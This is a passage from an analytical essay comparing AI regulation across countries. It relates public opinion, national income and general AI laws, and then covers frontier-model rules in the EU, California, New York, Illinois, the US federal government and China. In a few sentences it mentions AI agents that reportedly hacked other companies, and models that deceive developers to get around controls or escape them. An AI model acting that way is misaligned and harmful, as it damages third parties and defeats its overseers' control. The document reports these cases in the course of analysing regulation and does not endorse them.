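Even if optimistic people wanted weaker rules, their governments might not adopt them. *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (Page and Shapiro, 1983) compared changes in American opinion and policy between 1935 and 1979. The two usually moved in the same direction, especially when the change in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was prominent. *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (Burstein, 2003) reviewed the research and found that opinion affected policy in about three-quarters of the tests, with a stronger effect on issues that people cared about.

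An issue's prominence matters because politicians respond to votes, and most issues sway few votes. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 voters want compulsory safety tests for AI and 200 oppose them. If one supporter in a hundred would switch parties over this, but one opponent in ten would, a politician who backs the tests gains 7 votes and loses 20. Support for AI regulation is broad, but other concerns are more pressing. When the FII Institute asked Saudis for their top three national issues, the most common answers were the cost of living (54 percent) and unemployment (43 percent).

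*Dynamic Representation* (Stimson, MacKuen and Erikson, 1995) describes two ways that elections transmit public opinion. Voters can replace politicians, and politicians who fear this can change course beforehand. Neither works well in countries without competitive elections, such as China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where satisfaction with current AI rules is among the highest. Such governments may still respond to pressure. In *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016), Chen, Pan and Xu sent requests for help to 2,103 Chinese county governments, which were more likely to reply if the writer threatened to organise a protest or complain to higher officials. However, people who are content with AI have little reason to put this kind of pressure on their government.

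Companies have more influence when voters are not paying attention. *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (Culpepper, 2011) found that managers in Europe and Japan usually got the corporate takeover rules they wanted while the subject stayed technical and obscure. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) examined 1,779 proposed policy changes in the United States and found that average citizens' preferences had almost no independent effect after accounting for those of the rich and of organised groups, especially business. *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (Enns, 2015) replied that average and rich Americans usually want similar things, so average citizens often get their way whichever group policymakers follow.

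Premise 3 could still be true in a weaker form. Optimism may make people less likely to punish a government that does nothing, even if it doesn't make them demand weak rules. Companies would then face less resistance when they lobby against regulation. This is plausible because people in emerging economies have high confidence in big technology companies.

### The United States: a worried public and no general law

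Public worry about AI does not reliably lead to strict regulation. Americans were among the most worried people in Pew's 2025 survey, but Congress has passed no general AI law. Some states have passed their own rules.

Americans worry about AI, but how much regulation they want is less clear. In a 2025 survey of all 50 states by the Civic Health and Institutions Project, 41 percent of respondents thought federal AI regulation would not go far enough and 27 percent thought it would go too far, according to Stanford HAI. Others were unsure. In every state, concern about too little regulation was more common than concern about too much.

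Many Americans also doubt that their government would regulate AI well. Pew found that 44 percent trusted it to do so and 47 percent did not. Republicans, whose party held the presidency, were more trusting than Democrats (54 versus 36 percent). Ipsos' *AI Monitor* describes the country as an outlier for combining nervousness with low trust, but also reports that nearly all Americans want the government to play some role. People who want the government to act but don't trust it to act well may not push hard for any particular bill.

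Other obstacles have little to do with opinion. A federal law usually needs the support of both houses of Congress, including 60 of 100 senators, and the president, so a minority can block it. Many of the largest AI companies are American and can afford to lobby. The two parties' supporters also have similar views on whether regulation will go far enough, so neither party has an obvious way to win votes from the other by campaigning on the subject.

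Opinion within the United States gives mixed support to the idea that worry about AI makes people want regulation. Older people, who tend to be more worried about AI, were the most likely to fear too little regulation, at 51 percent of those aged 65 and over. But college graduates were also more likely to fear this than people with no more than a high-school education (46 percent compared with 34 percent), even though better-educated people are more positive about AI in most countries.

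The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. In that year's World Risk Poll, people in Northern and Western Europe were hopeful about AI on balance, while North Americans were evenly split. The law was therefore proposed where the public was more hopeful. The Economics Observatory describes the Act as public caution turned into regulation. That is hard to reconcile with the poll, although Europeans may have been hopeful about AI in general and cautious about particular uses. Two cases prove little about the rest of the world, but they show that a public's mood is a poor guide to what its government will do.

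### Optimism and the demand for rules

The first half of premise 3, that optimistic people want weaker rules, holds only in a narrow sense. In some optimistic countries, people are less likely to want additional rules, but there is little sign that they want AI to go unregulated. Most online adults in Nigeria and Brazil would probably want their governments to legislate on AI. Nobody has good data on what people in low-income countries want.

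Optimism can be a reason to regulate. In the Melbourne survey, 84 percent of people said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if laws or policies governed its responsible use. A government that hopes AI will make its country richer needs people to use AI, and may pass a law to reassure them.

A better test would compare optimists and pessimists in the same country and ask both about a specific rule, such as compulsory safety tests before the release of a powerful model. People asked about "regulation" in general can imagine anything from privacy notices to a ban, so an optimist in Lagos and a pessimist in Helsinki may have different laws in mind.

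## General AI laws in rich, middle-income and poor countries

National income and public mood are poor guides to which governments have passed general AI laws, meaning binding statutes that cover AI across many sectors. The European Union and South Korea have such laws, but so do Kazakhstan and Vietnam. Britain is rich and its public is worried about AI, yet it has none. Many of these laws, in rich and poorer countries alike, do less than their texts suggest because governments have postponed duties, deferred fines or not yet written the detailed rules.

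### Measuring strictness

Suppose the company with the medical chatbot wants to know which countries have the strictest rules. Its lawyers could compare them in at least six ways:

1. Legal force: do the rules bind the company or only advise it?
2. Breadth: how many uses of AI do they cover?
3. Timing: must the company test and document the chatbot before selling it, or only answer for harm afterwards?
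4. Penalties: what can a violation cost?
5. Enforcement: does a regulator have the staff and powers to act?
6. Commencement: do the duties apply yet?

The laws rank differently on maximum fines than on how soon they take effect. The EU's AI Act has by far the highest maximum fine, at €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for banned practices. South Korea's maximum is 30 million won (about $20,000), and Japan's law sets no fines for companies. Kazakhstan can already fine companies under its AI law, while the EU's main duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027.

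Published rankings vary for the same reason. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American research group, rates how well 80 countries' AI policies and practices fit democratic values. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) ranked Canada, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Britain highest, although three of the five had no general AI law. Counting laws doesn't measure strictness any better. Our World in Data warns in *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026) that one broad law can matter more than many narrow ones. National strategies are more common than general laws but are usually not binding. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) identified 95 of them by the end of 2025.

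A jurisdiction can have AI rules that cover many areas but have little legal force. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined rules relevant to general-purpose AI in places with no frontier model developer. They looked for provisions on assessing serious risks, evaluating AI, prohibiting some uses and reporting incidents. Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions covered at least three of these areas, but only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. Japan, Kenya and the EU had economy-wide provisions in all four areas, but none of Japan's or Kenya's were binding.

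One solution is to score each quality separately, as Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) do for a government's whole set of laws, guidelines and programmes in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*. Singapore, for example, can score well for describing good practice in detail but poorly for making it compulsory. The scores cover only what governments have written down, so a high score does not mean that anyone enforces the rules.

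### Ten jurisdictions

In the table below, "general law" means a statute in force that covers many sectors. The entries for public mood roughly summarize the surveys described earlier.

| Jurisdiction | Income group | Public mood | Legal position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | High | Mostly worried | General law, applying in stages; high-risk duties postponed |
| South Korea | High | Little worry | General law since January 22, 2026; most fines deferred |
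| Japan | High | Mostly hopeful | General law since 2025, without penalties for companies |
| United Kingdom | High | Worried | No general law; existing regulators apply shared principles |
| China | Upper-middle | Very hopeful | No general law; binding rules for particular services |
| Kazakhstan | Upper-middle | Little worry about jobs, otherwise unclear | General law since January 18, 2026 |
| Brazil | Upper-middle | Mixed | Bill before the lower house; binding rules in some sectors |
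| Vietnam | Middle, near the line between lower and upper | Probably hopeful, judging by its neighbours | General law since March 1, 2026; details still to come |
| India | Lower-middle | Hopeful, but worried about jobs | Voluntary guidelines; binding data-protection law |
| Kenya | Lower-middle | Fearful in 2021, unclear now | Bill not passed |

Kenya's position is as of July 30, 2026, and those of Britain, China and India are as of August 15. The list includes no low-income countries, so it can't be used to test the argument for that group.

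### The EU's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024. It bans a few practices and sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Prabhakar and colleagues list the provider's duties. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must set up risk management, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Afterwards, it must monitor how the system performs.

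The bans have applied since February 2025. Duties to tell people about AI-generated content and powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2026, according to 이 and 남 (2026), in *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수*. Most of the high-risk duties were due to start that month too, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit (a 16-month delay) and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers (a one-year delay). The amendment tightened the Act in one respect, by banning apps that create fake nude images of people.

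Europe's standards bodies have been slow to finish the technical standards, which is part of the difficulty. The Act requires providers to manage risk, but engineers need the standards to know which tests are sufficient.

Some countries have also been slow to name the authorities that will enforce the Act. Cullen International's *Status of national AI laws across Europe* (2026) surveyed 21 member states in June. Ten of them, including France, Germany and Spain, still had only proposals for laws that would name the authorities and set out their powers and sanctions. The EU probably has the strictest general AI law on paper, but a company selling a hiring tool there in December 2026 does not yet have to meet the law's main requirements.

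### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act puts separate duties on two kinds of AI. One is "high-impact" AI, which is defined by its use in fields such as health care, hiring and lending. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, describes the duties for this kind. Operators must explain the system's results and the main criteria behind them, summarise the training data, make a plan to protect users, provide for human supervision and document their safety measures. They must also make an effort to assess effects on fundamental rights beforehand.

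"High-performance" AI is defined mainly by the amount of computation used in training. The threshold is 10²⁶ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. If 10,000 chips each performed 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, reaching it would take:

10²⁶ ÷ (10⁴ × 10¹⁵) = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

Developers of such models must identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life and have a system for handling safety incidents. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that one system can fall into both categories. The medical chatbot would fall into both if it ran on a model above the threshold, while a small model built to choose job applicants would be high-impact but not high-performance. The threshold is a crude measure of danger, because a more efficient training method could produce an equally capable model with fewer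 operations.

Critics disagree about whether the Act is too strict or too weak. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from an American technology-policy think tank, objects that the Act's broad definitions cover ordinary tools and that its compute threshold is blunt. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, from a privacy professionals' association, argues that the government's decree delayed the Act's consequences and narrowed its reach. Both can be right, since ITIF's complaint is mainly about breadth and IAPP's is mainly about enforcement.

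South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT promised at least a year without fines in its notice on the *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*. IAPP quotes the ministry as wanting an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". According to the US International Trade Administration, South Korean officials will also generally defer investigations, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths or human-rights violations.

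Companies remain unsure what South Korea's AI Basic Act requires. Ten months after it took effect, a lawyer at a seminar in Seoul complained that it was still unclear who had which duties. The lawyer also said that victims had no adequate way to get compensation when an AI system acting on its own caused an accident (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*).

South Korea passed a general AI law even though its people were the least worried about AI in Pew's 2025 survey. Low public concern may have made lenient enforcement easier, but the government's wish to build an AI industry could explain the leniency equally well.

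### Rich countries with light rules: Japan and Britain

Japan's AI Promotion Act has been fully in force since September 1, 2025. It allows the government to plan research, ask companies for information, issue guidance and publicly name companies that do not cooperate, but not to fine them. Prabhakar and colleagues use Japan to show that a country can have an AI statute without the power to punish companies. They link Japan's policy to its ageing population and need for higher productivity.

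Japan fits premise 3, since its people are fairly hopeful and its rules are light. But the law may influence companies more than its lack of fines suggests. Naming a company can damage its reputation, and a firm that depends on good relations with a ministry may follow guidance as if it were compulsory. Schwab and colleagues warn that legal texts cannot show whether this happens.

Britain fits the premise less well. Its public is pessimistic about AI, yet it has no general AI law or general AI regulator. In 2023 the government asked existing regulators to apply five principles within their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a way to contest decisions. In January 2025 it accepted all 50 recommendations of a plan focused on wider use of AI.

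Britain has no general AI law, but its medical-device and data-protection rules can still apply to the medical chatbot. A company selling a new kind of product that no regulator covers would have more freedom. Comparing only general laws therefore doesn't show that sector rules can be strict for one product and absent for another.

### Middle-income countries with general laws: Kazakhstan and Vietnam

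Kazakhstan's president signed its AI law on November 17, 2025, and it took effect two months later. Khamidullina and Greshnikov's *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan* (2026) calls it the first specialised AI law in the Eurasian Economic Union, a trade bloc that includes Russia. Like the EU's AI Act, the law classifies AI systems by risk (EY, *Law on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). It bans manipulation, discrimination, the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, and emotion recognition without consent (Mammadov, *Kazakhstan adopts its first AI law*, 2026). The most dangerous systems, used in government and critical industries, must meet the same cybersecurity requirements as state systems.

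Kazakhstan's fines for misusing AI are small. Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan Introduces Fines for Misuse of Artificial Intelligence* reports that they apply to people and companies that mislead the public by not labelling AI-generated content, or whose use of AI causes harm. Kazakhstan sets fines in units that it adjusts every year. An individual pays 15 units, or 64,875 tenge in 2026. A large company that fails to label content pays 100 units, according to the Kazakh website Ismet.kz, which is 432,500 tenge, or less than $1,000. Authorities can also suspend or ban a system in some cases of repeated violation, which is a larger threat than the fines.

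It is unclear how much difference the law has made in practice. *AI without rules is a time bomb*, a blog post on the website of the Kazakh technology park Astana Hub, asserts that most companies do not know the law applies to them. This is weak evidence, but the claim is plausible because a small fine gives companies little reason to find out.

Vietnam's National Assembly passed its AI law on December 10, 2025. The law firm Rajah & Tann writes in *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* that much of the law comes from the EU's AI Act. Hogan Lovells adds in *Vietnam's AI law now in force* that it applies to some activity outside Vietnam. The law also provides for regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test products under supervision.

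Vietnam's AI law gives companies with older systems time to adapt. Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam Artificial Intelligence Law* (2026) reports a grace period of 12 months for systems in operation before March 1, 2026, or 18 months in health care, education and finance. A medical chatbot in use before that date therefore has until September 2027 to comply. The law also leaves much of the detail to later decrees, and according to The Shiv's *Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence*, its effects would probably be limited until the government issued them.

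These laws are probably weaker in practice than the EU's Act will be, but they count against a simple version of the argument. Two middle-income governments chose to legislate while Britain did not, and both borrowed the idea of stricter duties for riskier systems.

Vietnam is a less certain example of a country with a hopeful public and a strict law. People in nearby Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia are among the most excited about AI in the Ipsos surveys, but that is only indirect evidence of Vietnamese opinion. The evidence for Kazakhstan covers only worry about jobs, which was low.

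### China and India

China has no general AI law, but it has many binding rules on synthetic images and video, generative AI services and the labelling of AI-generated content. Its Cybersecurity Law has also contained provisions on AI since January 2026. Cullen International's *Global trends in AI regulation* (2026) treats China as the most extensive example of a jurisdiction that regulates AI through other laws and secondary rules.

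A company offering a public chatbot in China faces more compulsory duties than it would in Britain, although premise 3 would lead us to expect weak regulation in China because people there are very hopeful about AI. Many of these duties cover what the chatbot may say, so they are evidence of strict control over content as well as concern for safety.

India fits the argument best. It is poorer than the other Asian countries in the table, its people are hopeful about AI, and they were the least likely in the Melbourne survey to say that regulation was needed. In November 2025, the government published voluntary guidelines that favour light regulation and propose an incident database and a safety institute. But Indian companies must also follow a data-protection law whose main duties are being phased in. Growth policy could explain the light rules even if public opinion had no influence, since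 India's programmes also pay for computing power, datasets and training.

### Bills in Brazil and Kenya

Brazil's Senate approved a general AI bill on December 10, 2024. Covington's *Key Votes Expected on Brazil's Artificial Intelligence Legal Framework* (2024) describes it as modelled on the EU's AI Act. The lower house planned to vote on May 27, 2026, but missed that date because of political deadlock, disputes over sensitive provisions and the coming election, according to TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026). Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) reported that 37 other proposals were attached to the bill by October 1. In early November, Caldero's *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026) still described the bill as being before the lower house.

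Under Brazil's constitution, only the executive can propose new administrative structures, so the government had to submit a second bill to create the system that would supervise AI, as Barbieri Advogados' *Brazil's AI Act* explains. If the lower house makes significant changes to the main bill, the Senate must vote again.

Meanwhile, Brazil has strict rules for some uses of AI. TozziniFreire reports that since August 26, 2026, a resolution of the Federal Council of Medicine has prohibited AI systems from giving diagnoses, prognoses or treatment decisions directly to patients. A doctor must make the final decision. The council regulates the medical profession, so it may have little power over an app that patients download themselves. But in a hospital, the rule restricts the medical chatbot more directly than Japan's or South Korea's general law does.

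Kenya and Nigeria also have ambitious bills. Schwab and colleagues found that these contained some of the most demanding duties for AI providers among the 20 jurisdictions, including compulsory risk assessment. Neither country had passed its bill by July 30, 2026. The drafters evidently do not believe that poorer countries should regulate less, but a bill costs a government much less than a working regulator, and many bills never become law. South Africa withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026, before it had reached the stage of a bill.

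### Counting the cases

A binding general AI law here means a statute in force that puts enforceable duties on companies across many sectors. Japan's law does not qualify because it has no penalties.

| | Binding general law | No binding general law |
|---|---|---|
| High income | EU, South Korea | Japan, United Kingdom |
| Middle income | Kazakhstan, Vietnam | Brazil, China, India, Kenya |

Two of the four rich jurisdictions have such a law, compared with two of the six middle-income ones. This difference means very little, because distributing four laws at random among the ten jurisdictions would give the rich ones at least two about 55 percent of the time.

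Small changes in the definition of a general AI law also change the result. If Japan's statute counts, three of the four rich jurisdictions have such a law. If China's binding rules count and Japan's statute does not, the rate is one half in both groups. If a law counts only when its main duties already apply and are backed by penalties, the EU's high-risk rules, South Korea's Act and much of Vietnam's law do not yet qualify, which leaves only Kazakhstan.

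Counting the EU as 27 countries makes an even bigger difference. All its members are high-income, so 28 of 30 rich countries would have a binding general law, and income would look like an excellent predictor. But those 27 countries got the same law through one legislative process, so treating them as separate cases is an extreme form of the problem that Claessens and colleagues found with neighbouring countries.

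The same ten jurisdictions can be sorted by public mood:

| | Binding general law | No binding general law |
|---|---|---|
| Hopeful or little worried | South Korea | China, India, Japan |
| Worried | EU | United Kingdom |
| Mixed or uncertain | Kazakhstan, Vietnam | Brazil, Kenya |

One of the four hopeful countries has a binding general law, compared with one of the two worried jurisdictions. If Kazakhstan and Vietnam were counted as hopeful, three of the six hopeful countries would have such a law, the same rate as in the worried group.

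The ten cases can disprove the claim that poorer or more hopeful countries never pass binding AI laws, but not the claim that they pass them less often. Kazakhstan and Vietnam are on this list because they have such laws. A random sample of the roughly one hundred middle-income countries would probably have a far smaller share with them. Finding out whether rich countries outside the EU pass such laws more often would require a random sample of those countries too.

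### Statistical studies

Few statistical studies come close to testing whether income or optimism predicts national AI laws. The nearest cross-country evidence on income is *Lawful but Awful* (2025), which compared the year in which countries passed their first law against online misinformation with their GDP per person. Poorer countries tended to legislate slightly earlier, the opposite of what the argument predicts, but the correlation was weak. The comparison also doesn't account for what the laws did, so the United States appears as an early adopter because of a 1996 law that mainly protected internet platforms from liability. Governments can also use misinformation laws to silence critics, which gives some of them a motive that has little to do with safety.

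*Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared news coverage of AI, internet searches and regulatory activity. Rule-making accelerated most sharply when coverage was most enthusiastic. The amount of coverage did not help to predict regulation once the analysis accounted for how often people searched for AI. The post suggests that regulators may respond to a technology's prominence rather than to signs of danger. This would explain why countries that are hopeful about AI also legislate, but the statistical tests of public attention's role were inconclusive.

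Researchers have studied American states in more detail. *Investigating the Politics and Content of US State Artificial Intelligence Legislation* tested economic and political explanations for states' AI laws since 2018, and whether states followed one another. Brookings' *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* looked for what explains the number of AI bills introduced between January 2023 and October 2025. States are easier to compare than countries because they have similar institutions and publish similar records. But even the poorest American state is rich by world standards, so these studies cannot show what happens in poor countries.

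A direct test would follow every country year by year and estimate its chance of passing a general AI law from its income, public opinion, political system and ties to countries that already had one. It would count the EU as a single case. But few countries have passed such laws. Statisticians often want at least ten cases of a law being passed for each explanation they test, so there may not yet be enough to test two explanations at once. Researchers could learn more by studying narrower rules that more countries have adopted, such as compulsory labels on AI-generated content.

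### Other explanations for AI laws

Copying the EU explains the content of some AI legislation, including Vietnam's law and Brazil's bill, better than income does. But most governments have not copied it. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from an American think tank, found that only Peru had enacted laws resembling the EU's Act, while similar drafts in Canada and Brazil had stalled. That count does not include Vietnam. Similar laws can also arise without imitation. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* suggests that regulators everywhere face the same uncertainty about AI, and that the EU's Act is one experiment among several from which others can learn. Shared definitions and categories, as in Vietnam, are evidence of copying. South Korea's separate category for models above 10²⁶ operations looks more like a separate experiment.

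Trade ties might encourage governments to copy the rules of their main export markets, so that exporters need to meet only one standard. Britain fits this explanation poorly, because the EU is its largest trading partner and it has not copied the EU's AI Act. Exporters can also comply with EU rules without a change in the law at home.

State capacity probably matters more for enforcing AI laws than for passing them. CEPA cites analysts who doubt that Peru has the oversight to make its laws work, and Vietnam passed its law before writing the decrees it needs. But Japan and Britain have capable administrations and chose light rules, and France and Germany, which also have capable administrations, were late in naming authorities. Measuring capacity can be a problem too. CSIS uses the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index to show that emerging economies are less ready for AI, but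 that index includes a country's legal framework, so using it to predict AI laws would be partly circular.

Political systems affect how fast laws pass. Vietnam's government drafted its bill in under three months, according to IAPP's *Vietnam's first standalone AI law*, and the law took effect 81 days after the vote. Kazakhstan's took effect 62 days after the president signed it. In both countries the government faces little organised opposition. Brazil's bill, by contrast, has spent nearly two years in the lower house. China's authoritarian government could also pass a general law quickly, but has preferred separate rules that it can change more easily.

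Industrial policy may be the most underrated explanation for general AI laws, many of which are also plans to expand the industry. Vietnam passed its law while investing in AI and semiconductors, and Japan's law has "promotion" in its name. South Korea's Act supports data, business clusters and the adoption of AI, and amendments that took effect on July 21, 2026 direct public bodies to consider buying AI products first, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). Governments that are hopeful about AI therefore also have a reason to pass a general law, so passing one is weak evidence that a government is cautious.

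## Rules for the most capable models

Rules for frontier models need a separate test, because most governments have no frontier developer at home to regulate. A health ministry anywhere can refuse to buy a medical chatbot until it has seen test results, but inspecting the underlying model is much harder when the developer's staff and computers are in another country. A lack of frontier rules in Uganda would therefore be poor evidence of how Ugandans feel about AI.

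### Where frontier developers are based

Stanford HAI counts the "notable" AI models each country releases, using a database from the research group Epoch AI. In 2025 the United States released 50 and China 30. South Korea released five, and Canada, France, Hong Kong and Britain one each. A model counts for every country where one of its authors works, so some models count twice. Three companies, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, released 42 of the year's 95 notable models.

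Epoch also calls a model notable if it is highly cited or historically significant, so many of the 95 were not frontier models. Frontier development is even more concentrated. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, with data up to August 2026, shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computation used to train frontier models. Their best models are also close in quality. In March 2026 the top American model led the top Chinese one by only 2.7 percent, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index*.

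One of the two main hosts is therefore a rich country and the other an upper-middle-income one. Stanford HAI's list for 2025 includes no poorer country.

### The EU's duties for models with systemic risk

The EU's AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk". The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Act presumes this risk when a developer uses more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold if it is as capable as the most advanced ones. The threshold is a tenth of South Korea's, so the 10,000 chips in the earlier example would reach it in about 12 days.

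Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will. They can argue that a model is less dangerous than expected from its training, but the duties apply unless the Commission agrees. Developers must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any systemic risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Systemic risks include help with weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

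Companies can show compliance by following the EU's code of practice. In 2025 the website TechBriefly reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to the code and that Meta had refused. Meta has the same duties but must find another way to show that it meets them.

The EU's rules apply when a developer places a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. The European Commission interprets this broadly. Letting Europeans download a model counts, and using a model only inside a company can also count if that use is essential to a service the company provides to others. But this interpretation is not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could reject it.

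The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In September a spokesman said the Commission could also restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, as Cornelißen reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

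The Commission's AI Office has begun to use its powers. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked other companies, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *AI must remain under human direction*. Lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. Staffing may also limit the Office, since the unit that evaluates models had only 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

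### California, New York and Illinois

California's *SB 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties apply to "large frontier developers", those with annual revenues above $500 million. The law addresses "catastrophic risk", the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control.

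A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces these risks, and then follow it. When it releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. The law lets each developer set its own thresholds for acceptable risk, so a company with a lax framework can comply more easily than one with a strict framework.

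Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but the definition is narrow. Suppose an AI agent hacks another company and causes $10 million in damage but hurts nobody. The developer would probably have to report this only if the agent had deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same thresholds and much of the same wording. Both take effect on January 1, 2027. The final text from the New York State Senate shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. It also requires large developers to file an ownership statement and to pay for the office that supervises them. That office can add reporting requirements without a new law.

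Illinois also has a 72-hour deadline. Its main addition is an annual independent audit, which the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require of large developers from 2028. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish the report with sensitive details removed. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes Illinois as the first state to require such audits. But the auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework, so a developer with a lax framework could still pass.

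| | Models covered | Regulator | Maximum fine | Jurisdictional trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Over 10²⁵ operations, or designated | AI Office | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | Placing the model on the EU market |
| California | Over 10²⁶ operations | Office of Emergency Services, attorney general | $1 million per violation | Not stated |
| New York | Over 10²⁶ operations | Office in the Department of Financial Services, attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Developing, deploying or operating the model at least partly in the state |
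| Illinois | Over 10²⁶ operations | Emergency Management Agency, attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York for filing a statement, otherwise not stated |

The states' fines apply only to large developers, and a $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of such a developer's annual revenue. Bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent, because the laws also make it illegal to mislead the public about catastrophic risks.

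### The US federal government

Congress has not passed a frontier safety law, and the president has tried to limit the states' laws. A December 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that hindered a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). New York and Illinois completed their laws despite the order.

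In June 2026 the federal government became much more interventionist. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), on the legal website Lawfare, describes an executive order that month calling for developers to voluntarily give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

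These events show that a country without a frontier law can still stop a release. This may burden developers more than California's law does, because they cannot tell in advance what the government will accept.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three proposals before Congress in early December. All would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go furthest on releases by requiring approval before a developer launches an advanced model, which the EU does not require. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for some harms. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

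### China's checks before release

China regulates the release of models mainly through its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. A company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which also supervises online content, runs the system. Authorities can order changes, suspend a service or block a foreign one.

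The measures have no computation threshold, so they can apply to a modest chatbot as well as a frontier model. They do not apply to models that are not offered to the public in China, so a laboratory could train a dangerous model and use it internally without going through this process. The assessment mostly concerns prohibited content, discrimination and the legality of training data. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, discusses loss of control and help with weapons, but it is not binding.

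China is stricter than the United States about some dangers and less strict about others. Chinese companies need official clearance before launching a public chatbot, which no American statute requires. But California requires large developers to publish how they deal with catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally, and China's measures do not.

The two countries differ in income, but both governments want their own companies to lead in AI, and both can stop a release without asking a court first. Neither country has a national statute that requires developers to test frontier models for catastrophic risks. Hosting the leading companies may explain these similarities, since it gives a government companies to regulate and an industry to protect.

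### Income and hosting

The table below compares places that released at least one notable model in 2025. The figures are from Stanford HAI, and the table leaves out Hong Kong because it is part of China.

| | Notable models in 2025 | Income group | Binding rules for frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | High | Three state laws, one of them in force; no federal statute |
| China | 30 | Upper-middle | Checks before public release, mainly of content |
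| South Korea | 5 | High | Safety duties above 10²⁶ operations, with most fines deferred |
| EU | 1 (France) | High | Safety duties above 10²⁵ operations, with large fines |
| Canada | 1 | High | None; a draft AI law stalled |
| United Kingdom | 1 | High | None; a government institute tests models by agreement |

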